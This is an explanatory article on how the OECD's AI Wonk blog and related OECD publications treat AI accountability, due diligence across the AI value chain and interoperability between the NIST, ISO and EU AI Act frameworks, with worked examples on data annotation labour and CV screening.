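# The AI Wonk on AI risk management, accountability and tools for trustworthy AI

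## The blog and the ideas it builds on

The AI Wonk is the blog of OECD.AI, the artificial intelligence (AI) policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that carries out economic research and helps its member countries agree on policy standards. It opened OECD.AI in February 2020 to gather data on AI research, jobs and skills, along with a record of national AI policies. A brief by the OECD (2021) lists the blog as part of the site. Posts have estimated reading times of two to ten minutes. They cover many areas of AI policy, but a good number concern the risks of AI systems: who is accountable for the harm a system causes, how organisations should manage risk when there are several frameworks to choose from, and which tools help to make a system trustworthy.

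### Authors and disclaimer

OECD staff write many of the posts. One frequent author, Karine Perset, is acting head of the OECD's AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division and oversees OECD.AI, according to the AI Standards Hub's short biography, *Karine Perset*. Guests from government, business, universities and civil society write the rest. The OECD's *Stefan Janusz* profiles one such contributor, an official in the United Kingdom's Government Office for Artificial Intelligence.

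The OECD recently changed how it describes the blog's purpose. At the end of September 2026, it still described the blog, on a home page titled *The AI Wonk*, as a space where its Network of Experts on AI and guest contributors held "an ongoing conversation about the OECD AI Principles". By November, it was describing the blog on a new home page, *The AI Wonk Blog*, as offering "evidence-based insights" on AI developments, research and policy from OECD experts and guests, and it no longer mentioned the Principles there.

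The disclaimer stayed the same. Under it, the opinions in a post belong to its authors alone, and the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental initiative now joined with the OECD's AI work) and their member countries may officially take a different view. A post is therefore weak evidence of OECD policy, even when the head of the division wrote it. The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the legal instrument that contains the Principles, records what governments have agreed. OECD reports fall between the two in authority. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes many of them, and they can carry a caveat. For example, a December 2024 report on the pilot of a reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI includes a note that its positions do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD members.

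Many posts announce or summarise work of this kind. The OECD used the blog in July 2024 to launch a public consultation on AI risk thresholds, and in February 2025 Lee Tiedrich, Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito presented a GPAI report on intellectual property and AI training data. For these posts, the underlying document is the better authority. In other posts, outside authors argue for their own views. In September 2026 Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, writing under the label "Civil society", argued that the new version of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework supports interoperability with European Union law. OECD.AI hosts that framework, so a guest post can still concern the OECD's own work.

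The OECD's tag page for "accountability" lists ten posts that show the mixture. The oldest, by Juraj Čorba, Yoichi Iida, Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset (20 May 2024), reports the revision of the OECD AI Principles. Adriano Koshiyama, who co-founded the auditing company Holistic AI, wrote with three co-authors that algorithm audits are becoming the norm, as financial audits did (4 July 2024). Frank Ryan, Niki Iliadis and George Gor presented proposals from The Future Society, a non-profit, for the international network of AI safety institutes (18 November 2024). Lee Tiedrich, Elena Simperl of King's College London and two others argued for standard data licences (27 January 2025). The newest post, by Martin Marzidovšek (23 May 2025), introduces explainable AI.

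### The OECD AI Principles

OECD member countries adopted the Principles in May 2019, and the adherents updated them in May 2024. The OECD calls the Recommendation that contains them the first intergovernmental standard on AI and counts 47 adherents, some of them outside its membership. The Recommendation is soft law: an adherent makes a political commitment, and no court enforces it against a company. Five of the principles state values:

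- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five more are recommendations to policymakers, on subjects such as research funding, skills and international co-operation. The Recommendation also defines an AI system, roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD's definition in laws or guidance, so their frameworks have a common starting point.

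The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* opens with the rule that "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. AI actors are the organisations and individuals that play an active part in a system's lifecycle. They should also ensure "traceability", which means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. They should apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle" and adopt responsible business conduct, the subject of the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. These risks include harmful bias and threats to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property.

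Under the principle, an actor's duty to manage risk depends on its role, the context and its "ability to act". If a bank buys a credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses a loan, the principle applies to both the developer and the bank, but its wording does not divide the blame between them.

The OECD distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility. Liability generally refers to the adverse legal consequences of what a person or organisation did or failed to do. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, in both legal and non-legal settings. Accountability is an ethical or managerial expectation that an organisation will make its systems function properly and demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or by allowing an audit where one is justified. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one next time. The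 accountability principle does not create a right to compensation, and an organisation can meet it and still lose in court, or escape liability without giving any explanation.

### Trustworthy and trusted

The OECD uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that embody the Principles. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on whether people trust it. Doctors may trust a diagnostic program that misreads the scans of older patients, or refuse to use an accurate one.

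Official texts tend to treat trustworthiness as a cause of trust. In a paper on the 2024 revision, the OECD gives "innovation and trust in AI" as the aim of the Principles and the stewardship of trustworthy AI as the means. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues similarly in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that managing risks will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". This prediction holds only if people can tell a sound system from an unsound one. Advertising can also raise trust without any change to the system. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness is useful when reading the blog. According to the summary of an April 2026 post by Joy Aston, on the OECD's tag page for the United Kingdom, a British transparency standard for government algorithms strengthens both public trust and accountability. Surveys could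 test the claim about trust, but testing the claim about accountability would require checking what officials record and whether they answer for it.

Trustworthiness is also broader than technical quality. NIST names seven characteristics. Three concern how well a system works: it should give accurate and dependable results, avoid endangering people, and withstand attacks and failures. The other four are privacy, fairness, output that people can understand, and accountability combined with transparency. An engineer can measure a model's accuracy in a laboratory, but whether anyone is accountable for the model depends on the organisation around it.

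### The AI system lifecycle

The Principles attach duties to phases of a system's life, which the OECD sets out in *Advancing accountability in AI*, its page for a 2023 report of that name. The stages are:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. model building and validation, which includes testing
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring

When planning software that ranks job applications, for example, someone decides what counts as a good candidate. The developers then gather past applications, train a model on them and test it on applications that were not used in training. Once an employer starts using the software, someone has to monitor whether its rankings stay sound as jobs and applicants change. A fault at one stage may become apparent only at a later one. If the past applications reflect years of biased hiring, the employer may discover the bias from the rankings.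 By then several organisations may have handled the system, each seeing only part of the process.

### Four frameworks and their status in late 2026

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, under a mandate from Congress. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers risk management across the whole organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems. Map means establishing a system's context and risks, Measure means assessing those risks, and Manage means acting on them.

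Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also added companion documents, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Its page *AI Risk Management Framework* also lists a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though the lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand for now. NIST's general AI topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still uses the framework's old name.

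The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 31000, a set of voluntary guidelines for managing any type of risk in any organisation. The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO is working on a third edition. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It specifies requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation controls the AI products it provides or uses (ISO/IEC, 2023). Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation can have an outside body certify that it conforms, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not individual AI products.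 The standard has not changed since 2023, though it became a European standard in 2026 (CEN, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026).

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is a law that binds the developers and deployers of AI systems within its scope. The European Union published it in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as sorting CVs or scoring applicants for credit. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, and most other systems face no new rules.

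In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The resulting schedule appears in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

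| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement begins for the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
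| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as employment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI embedded in regulated products |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the matching "harmonised standard", a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, reports that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the others. Companies preparing for the high-risk rules therefore have a binding text and a date for compliance, but few detailed specifications for how to comply.

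The posts and the OECD reports behind them apply these ideas to three questions. When an AI system harms someone, which of the organisations involved in its lifecycle is accountable? If a company has done the work that one framework requires, how far can that work replace what another requires? And if a tool is listed in the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public online database, what does the listing prove about the tool or a system built with it?

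## Accountability across the AI lifecycle

The OECD's accountability principle does not specify how the organisations behind an AI system should divide the work of preventing harm. Accountability under the principle goes beyond responsibility for a single task. For example, a worker may be responsible for one wrong label in a training dataset, but the company that releases the finished system has to show that it checked the labels.

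Two OECD publications set out procedures for meeting this expectation. One, from February 2023, describes how to manage a system's risks from planning to operation. The other, from February 2026, covers what a company should do about harm that also involves other companies.

### The four steps of the 2023 report

The OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI* on 23 February 2023, four weeks after NIST released its risk-management framework. Drawing on that framework, ISO 31000 and its own general guidance on due diligence, the OECD set out four steps:

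1. **Define** the scope, context and criteria. The organisation works out which principles, people and actors matter at each phase of the lifecycle.
2. **Assess** the risks. It looks for problems at the individual, aggregate and societal levels and judges how likely and how serious each one is.
3. **Treat** the risks by stopping, preventing or reducing harm, in proportion to its likelihood and scope.
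4. **Govern** the process. This includes building a culture of risk management, monitoring and reviewing the work, keeping records and consulting others.

The aggregate level matters because small risks can add up. If one employer's hiring software is slightly biased against older applicants, a few people lose an interview. If hundreds of employers use the same software, those applicants may struggle to find work anywhere in their field.

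An organisation should repeat the steps at each phase of the lifecycle and use what it learns in one phase to revisit the others. The developer of the hiring software might assess the past applications for bias during data collection, treat any bias by changing the data, and return to the data or the model if monitoring later shows a problem with the rankings.

The technical checks also change from phase to phase. For data, the usual check is a data protection impact assessment, which can cover the risk that someone has deliberately corrupted the training data. For the model, the developer considers how much an attacker could know about it and whether an attack could come during training or use, and can also test whether the model's answers reveal who was in the training data. At deployment, developers of generative AI can limit how many outputs a user may request, filter unsafe requests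 or write fixed responses to them. They can also put restrictions in a licence, although these are hard to enforce once anyone can download the model.

These steps suit an organisation that controls the system or some part of it. They include no separate step for repairing harm, and they are of little help to a company that discovers abuse at one of its suppliers.

### The Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI

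The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, and Abelson and Bijelic (2026) presented it on The AI Wonk the same day in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*. They call it the first internationally agreed, government-backed due diligence guidance for AI and say it has the support of all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union. Their first example of a risk is that people who label and moderate training data can face low wages, long hours and distress from harmful content. They also argue that responsible companies gain a competitive edge and can grow faster, but give no data to support this.

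The Guidance builds on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, a set of recommendations from governments to companies that dates from 1976 and last changed in 2023. It applies their due diligence process to AI in six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems. For example, a company gives senior managers oversight of AI risks and tells suppliers what it expects of them.
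2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts, the OECD's term for harm to people, the environment or society.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate those impacts.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has found and done.
6. Provide for remediation, or co-operate in it, when appropriate.

A company should work on all six steps at the same time and keep repeating them. The OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement and does not expect companies to resolve every problem immediately. A company that cannot address every harm right away should begin with the most significant, judged by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. One of the OECD's examples of wide reach is a biased welfare system that causes thousands of families to lose financial aid.

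The Guidance sorts companies into three groups by activity, a scheme that the OECD first developed in the 2023 report:

- **Group 1, suppliers of AI inputs,** provides data, annotation, code, finance, computing power or hardware.
- **Group 2, developers and operators,** designs, builds, tests, deploys, operates or monitors AI systems.
- **Group 3, users,** consists of companies in any sector that use AI in their operations, products or services.

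A company can belong to more than one group. A developer that labels its own data is in Groups 1 and 2, and a bank that modifies a model and redeploys it for its own purposes may move from Group 3 into Group 2. The OECD's terms also differ from those in the EU AI Act. A bank that only uses a system is a "deployer" under the Act, but the OECD calls it a user and uses "deploy" to mean making a system available.

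### Causing, contributing and direct links

A company's group affects which practical measures are relevant to it. What it owes after a particular harm depends on how it was involved. The OECD distinguishes three forms of involvement:

| Involvement | When it applies | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own activities produce the harm. | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred. |
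| Contribution | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with those of others, or they cause, facilitate or incentivise another organisation to do so. The contribution must be substantial. | Stop or prevent the contribution, remedy that part of the harm, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk. |
| Direct link | The harm is connected to the company's products, services or operations through a business relationship. | Use leverage to get the business partner to prevent or reduce the harm. |

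"Leverage" is a company's ability to influence a business partner. If a company has too little leverage, the OECD expects it to try to build more, for instance by joining with other customers as far as competition law allows.

Two versions of an OECD scenario show that whether a developer contributes to harm depends on what it could have foreseen as well as what its product made possible. In the first, a company develops and sells software that monitors workers' emails and behaviour and flags frequent negative statements about their employer. The buyer, a business with a reported fine for unlawful union busting, uses it to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss. The developer contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked sufficient safeguards and the buyer's record made abuse more likely. In the second, an academic institution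 obtains the software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its own staff. The OECD finds no substantial contribution by the developer in this case, since the stated use was unlikely to do harm and the customer was not foreseeably high-risk.

### A worked example: abusive data annotation

Suppose an annotation company pays workers to label violent and abusive text so that a language model can learn to avoid producing it. The workers have low pay, long shifts and no psychological support. A developer buys the labelled text and trains a model on it, and a bank uses the model to answer customers' questions. *Exploitation and Poor Working Conditions for AI Data Annotators* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes similar conditions in Kenya and Colombia, where workers suffered psychological distress, physical ailments and violations of their labour rights. Software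 generated the entry's explanation from a news article, so it is not an OECD investigation.

Even if the model works perfectly for the bank's customers, the annotators will still have suffered, and a test of the finished system would not detect this harm.

**The annotation company** causes the harm, so it should end the abusive conditions and try to restore the workers to the position they would have been in without the abuse. This could mean compensating them for lost earnings and medical costs, providing psychological care, and changing its shifts and policies to prevent further abuse. The company is still expected to do this where local labour law is weak, because the OECD's recommendations can go further than the law.

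**The developer** is, at first, directly linked to the harm. The OECD reaches this conclusion in a very similar scenario, where a company developing a skin cancer detection system buys images from a supplier whose workers report damage to their mental health. The developer should press the annotation company to improve, for example by agreeing a plan with deadlines and making future orders depend on progress. It should also press the company to compensate the workers, although the developer itself does not owe them a remedy. If pressure fails, the developer can suspend the relationship or, as a last resort, end it. Before ending it, the developer should consider the consequences for others, including annotators who could lose their jobs.

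If the developer keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing, the OECD says the developer's direct link "may evolve into a contribution to the impact over time", and it would then owe a remedy for its share. The OECD does not say how long this takes. The developer might also be contributing from the start if it set prices and deadlines that the supplier could meet only by overworking its staff. The definition of contribution includes incentivising another organisation to cause harm, and the OECD separately tells companies to examine their own purchasing practices. But the Guidance has no scenario covering this, and it gives no numerical threshold for a "substantial" contribution.

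The bank is the hardest case because it has no contract with the annotation company and the OECD's scenario stops at the developer. The bank is probably directly linked too, since the definition of a direct link does not expressly require a contract and the model is part of the bank's operations. If so, it should ask the developer what risks it has found among its suppliers, what it is doing about them and whether it is helping to provide a remedy. If the developer will not answer, the bank can consult academic studies, reports by non-governmental organisations or safety ratings while it keeps asking.

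In practice the bank may do very little. The OECD allows users to weigh AI risks against their other business risks, so the bank could reasonably prioritize a more severe problem elsewhere, provided it can justify the choice. Leaving the developer may not be realistic, since only a handful of companies supply general-purpose models. In that case the OECD recommends that the bank report the problem internally, keep monitoring the developer and reconsider its decision if circumstances change.

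The workers could still end up with nothing. If the annotation company closes before it pays them and the other two companies are only directly linked, the Guidance does not call for either to pay in its place. A developer also loses much of its influence once it has the labels and no longer needs the supplier. The Guidance has no formula for dividing the cost when several companies have contributed.

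Each company's involvement also has to be judged separately for each harm. If the bank used a biased model to refuse loans, its own decisions would harm the applicants, and the question would be whether the developer had contributed through poor design or testing.

### Objections to the "risk-agnostic" approach

The Guidance uses the annotation example to illustrate the involvement test, but sets no specific standards for annotation work, such as minimum pay or limits on exposure to disturbing material. The OECD left these out deliberately, taking what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text will stay current as understanding of AI risks develops. It points to the many existing frameworks that describe risks and expects each company to identify its own priorities.

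OECD Watch, which represents civil society before the OECD committee that promotes the Guidelines, calls the omission "a serious gap". It spent two years pressing for a stronger text and objects that the result does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. It wanted a list of harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, with detailed examples. It also criticises the OECD for not drawing attention to governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI.

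The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) made a similar complaint on the day of publication, arguing that concrete recommendations would have let workers compare a company's practice with OECD standards. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* describes the guidance as "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC also objects that the OECD limits stakeholder engagement to information and consultation and overlooks collective bargaining.

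Some of these criticisms go too far. TUAC faults the OECD for not acknowledging labour abuses in the AI value chain and the use of AI against unions, but two of the OECD's main scenarios are about those problems. The Guidance also recommends a plan that lets stakeholders monitor a company's due diligence, and it warns companies against helping to repress peaceful protest. The critics are right that these are scattered examples, with no systematic account of the harms or of what would count as an adequate response. A fixed list could become outdated, or encourage a company to stop looking once it had checked every item. But without any list, a developer that made token improvements at its annotation supplier could claim to have followed the Guidance, and the workers would have no specific standard to cite in response.

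The Manushya Foundation, a civil society organisation that works in Southeast Asia, raises a more fundamental objection that a longer list of risks would not address. In *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco (2026) argues that the OECD treats AI harms as manageable business risks and ignores the systems of extraction and exploitation behind them.

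OECD Watch still considers the Guidance useful. It values the emphasis on affected people and notes that the six steps cover matters missing from many other laws and standards. Petterson (2026), in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, reviews both sets of criticisms and concludes that companies should apply the Guidance anyway because it covers the whole value chain. The OECD also planned to add detail through an online tool with examples for particular risks and users. AusNCP, the Australian body that promotes the Guidelines, gave the launch date as the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026 in its notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. OECD Watch said it would urge the OECD to cover the leading risks in the tool.

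### Voluntary standards and National Contact Points

The Guidance is voluntary for companies, so no authority can fine a developer for ignoring it. The OECD keeps its recommendations separate from questions of legal liability, and a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law. Some laws now include binding due diligence duties based on the Guidelines, but the OECD warns companies not to treat the Guidance as a blueprint for complying with them.

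Governments, by contrast, have committed to the Guidelines. According to the OECD, all 52 adhering countries have a National Contact Point (NCP), which promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints against companies. Some NCPs consist of civil servants, while others include independent experts or representatives of business, unions and civil society.

Anyone can bring a complaint, known as a "specific instance", to the NCP of a country where the company operates or is based, even if the events took place elsewhere. The annotators in the example could therefore complain about the developer in its home country. The NCP first decides whether the issues merit further examination. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025) of an international trade union's complaint about a British bank explains that this decision is not a finding against the company. If the case proceeds, the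 NCP offers mediation or other assisted negotiation. At the end it must publish a statement and can make recommendations.

An NCP's actions do not have the force of law, according to TeachBHR's *OECD National Contact Point Complaints*, so it cannot order the developer to compensate anyone. Its influence depends on the company's willingness to negotiate and on the effect of a public statement. The OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026) shows that NCPs brought more companies into mediation than in previous years, but a smaller share of cases ended in agreement, and some NCPs lacked sufficient resources. Complainants have some recourse against a weak NCP, because OECD Watch and TUAC can file a submission alleging that it has failed in its duties, according to OECD Watch's *About National Contact Points (NCPs)*. Every NCP also undergoes periodic peer review.

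### Audits, thresholds and transparency

Other AI Wonk posts propose ways to check systems and the organisations behind them. Koshiyama and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, describe audits that document a system and test it for bias, efficacy, robustness, privacy and explainability. They caution that an audit provides assurance only against the rules it covers. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias alone. None of the five categories covers the working conditions of annotators. Choi and Rogers (2025), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report on an expert discussion of thresholds, points set in advance above which a developer must take extra precautions. US aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. A similar figure is hard to set for advanced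 AI because it has too little incident data and too many uses, though some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds. Five months later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still considered it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

Kamya Jagadish (2025), in *Building trust in AI*, says that standard technical documentation often fails to inform non-specialists, and that overlapping reporting schemes make companies hard to compare. Jagadish, who works on public policy at the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a simpler summary for each AI model and a common reporting format, and uses the company's own Transparency Hub as an example to follow. The United Kingdom already requires central government departments to publish standard records of how and why they use algorithmic tools.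 Aston (2026), in *Designing transparency for government AI*, counts 125 published records and dates the requirement to 2025, but Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, date it to 2024. Aston, who leads the policy, argues that earlier disclosure could have reduced the harm from failures such as the 2020 algorithm that estimated school exam grades and unfairly favoured private school students. The department in charge is still studying how to balance this openness against security risks such as cyberattacks.

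## Interoperability between risk-management frameworks

The Due Diligence Guidance is one of many documents a company may have to follow. A developer in the United States might use the NIST AI RMF to manage its risks, seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because a customer wants one, and fall under the EU AI Act once it sells in Europe. Interoperability is the degree to which work done under one framework also satisfies another. It is high when, for example, the developer can use one set of bias tests for all three instead of repeating the tests in a different form for each.

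The OECD took the idea of interoperability from data protection. Caira (2023), in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, quoted two earlier OECD definitions to a policy network of the Internet Governance Forum. Under one, privacy regimes are interoperable when they work together so that data can cross borders with consistent protection. The other describes "a pragmatic arrangement to promote policy coherence". The first is more demanding because it excludes arrangements that leave people with less protection.

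Frameworks can be interoperable without having identical rules. If two frameworks set different limits for acceptable bias, a company can still check the same test results against both. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* that governments aim for coherence "without requiring identical rules across jurisdictions".

Mutual recognition of certificates goes further than interoperability. It means that an authority in one jurisdiction accepts a certificate from another without repeating the check. Without mutual recognition, a company can still reuse its records, but it may have to show them to a second inspector. Faveri and colleagues warn that AI certification schemes are multiplying without mutual recognition agreements.

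Engineers also use "interoperability" to describe software that works together. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, for example, lets AI agents from different developers exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to outside tools and databases. Two products can use both protocols even if their makers manage risk differently.

### The OECD's argument

The OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability warned that a proliferation of incompatible frameworks could make trustworthy AI "more complex and costly in practice", and therefore less effective and harder to enforce. According to OECD plans for its work, the group wanted standards bodies and governments to co-ordinate before they built their frameworks into law or common practice. Frameworks have clearly multiplied. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the OECD now tracks well over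 a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding.

Karine Perset said at a Council of Europe webinar in early 2023 that companies work across borders and therefore face several frameworks at once, according to Biometric Update's *AI risk management evolves now it has to interoperate*. Governments sign up to frameworks, but businesses have to implement them. On The AI Wonk, Abelson and Bijelic argue in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* that the surge in frameworks complicates matters for companies because jurisdictions define risk management differently. They add that a company that follows the Guidance could avoid the "substantial costs of retrofitting systems" for each region, but they don't estimate those costs.

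The OECD argues that the frameworks require largely the same steps. If so, companies can use a single shared mapping between them instead of starting again in every market. The OECD expects this to reduce compliance costs for companies and enforcement costs for governments.

The savings are plausible, since a company that keeps one inventory of its AI systems will spend less than a company that keeps three. Whether people stay equally well protected depends on what each framework requires at a given step, and two frameworks can require very different things at steps with the same name.

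### The Common guideposts paper

The main evidence that the frameworks' steps match is the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (November 2023). The OECD's expert group had planned to first map existing frameworks, and those still in development, onto the four steps of the OECD's 2023 accountability report: define, assess, treat and govern. It would then compare the concepts and terms in each framework and look for gaps. The group intended to include work by ISO, NIST, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the EU and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself.

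The OECD found that the frameworks it analysed differ in some elements but all follow "a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent risk management process". Two processes are functionally equivalent if their steps do the same job, whatever the steps are called. This finding is about procedure, so two companies could both assess the risk of the same product, as their frameworks require, and still make different decisions, with one selling it and the other withdrawing it.

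Four months before the paper came out, Caira reported that most of the differences between frameworks relate to the "govern" step. One reason may be that this step covers many tasks, namely company culture, monitoring, record-keeping, communication and consultation. Frameworks divide these tasks in different ways. For example, ISO 31000 treats monitoring and review as a separate part of the process, while the NIST framework, as the OECD describes it, includes them in internal governance.

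The table below matches the four steps to their nearest counterparts, using the provisions and terms that the OECD lists in the 2026 Guidance.

| OECD step | NIST AI RMF | ISO 31000 process | EU AI Act | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Scope, context and criteria | Identify known and foreseeable risks (Art. 9) | Step 2: initial scoping |
| Assess | Map and Measure | Risk assessment | Analyse and evaluate those risks (Art. 9) | Step 2: in-depth assessment |
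| Treat | Manage | Risk treatment | Adopt measures against the risks (Art. 9) | Step 3: cease, prevent and mitigate |
| Govern | Govern, with parts of Measure and Manage | Monitoring and review; recording and reporting | Quality management (Art. 17); monitoring after sale (Art. 72); information for deployers (Art. 13) | Steps 1, 4 and 5: embed, track and communicate |
| No separate step | None listed | None listed | None listed | Step 6: remediation |

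Some of the matches are loose. In its glossary, the OECD pairs NIST's Measure function with "assess", but in its list of provisions it places parts of Measure under tracking results. Both placements are reasonable, because a company measures risk both before and after it releases a system. ISO 31000 and its adaptation for AI, ISO/IEC 23894, match much more closely. According to a summary in the OECD database of AI policies, ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds material specific to AI, along with annexes of common objectives and sources of risk. A company that already uses ISO 31000 can therefore extend its process to AI without rearranging it.

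### The roadmap and the glossary

The 2026 Guidance turned this comparison into a reference for companies. Each of the six due diligence steps opens with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, and the OECD calls the set of tables a roadmap. The table for the first step covers 18 frameworks, from the EU AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act to voluntary codes in Canada and Japan. For the second step, in which a company identifies its risks, the related provisions include Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act, clauses 6.3 and 6.4 of ISO 31000, and all five categories of NIST's Map function.

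The OECD says that a company can meet "many of the expectations" of due diligence by meaningfully implementing other frameworks. On the blog, Abelson and Bijelic say that following the Guidance can also help a company meet expectations from several sources. The OECD warns, however, that the roadmap "is not an equivalency framework", since the scope and nature of the expectations may vary.

The entries show why the warning is necessary. For the first due diligence step, the OECD cites all the main requirements clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 (4 to 10) and items 1.1.1 to 9.6.3 of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. A company can use these references to identify the relevant documents, but it still has to read them to learn what it must do. The roadmap does not explain how the provisions differ or which are stricter.

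The Guidance deals with differences in vocabulary in an annex. Each entry explains how the OECD uses a term, how other frameworks use it and what it means in the Guidance. One entry covers "define", "identify", "map" and "scope":

- **Define** is the term in the OECD's 2023 report. The organisation sets the scope and context of an AI system and the criteria for judging its risks.
- **Identify** is the due diligence term. The company searches all its operations, products and business relationships for the areas where risks are most likely and most significant.
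- **Map** is NIST's term. The organisation describes a system's purpose and uses, the risks from its components, including software and data, and its effects on individuals, groups and society.
- **Scope** is the term in ISO 31000.

The OECD concludes that all four words "generally refer to the same broad set of actions" and uses "define" to cover them all. It considers NIST's version the most specific to AI.

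The common label is convenient, but mapping starts with a particular AI system, while identifying starts with the whole business. A developer could map a chatbot thoroughly, including where its training data came from, and never ask how much the data annotators earned. A company that wants to use its NIST records for due diligence would have to add that question. In its entry on due diligence, the OECD similarly names the explicit coverage of business relationships as the key difference from other frameworks.

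### A worked example: CV screening in two markets

Suppose a US firm sells employers in the United States and the EU software that ranks job applications. The firm follows the NIST AI RMF and has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the EU AI Act, it is a "provider", meaning a company that develops a system and places it on the market, and its customers are deployers. CV screening is a high-risk use, and the rules for it apply from 2 December 2027, so the firm has about a year to prepare.

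Much of its existing paperwork will be useful:

| Existing record | EU duty that it can support |
|---|---|
| Description of the software's purpose, users and affected groups | Identifying foreseeable risks; technical documentation |
| Sources of past applications and checks on their quality | Data governance |
| Tests of accuracy and of bias by age, sex or ethnicity | Risk management; accuracy and robustness |
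| Monitoring plan and log of complaints and failures | Monitoring after sale |
| Policies, staff roles and internal reviews | Quality management |

The firm will probably have to change these files before handing them over. If it tested the software only on American applications, for example, the results may be a poor guide to how the software ranks candidates in Poland or Portugal. But the firm already has the test method, the staff and a record of earlier problems, all of which a competitor starting from nothing would need to put in place.

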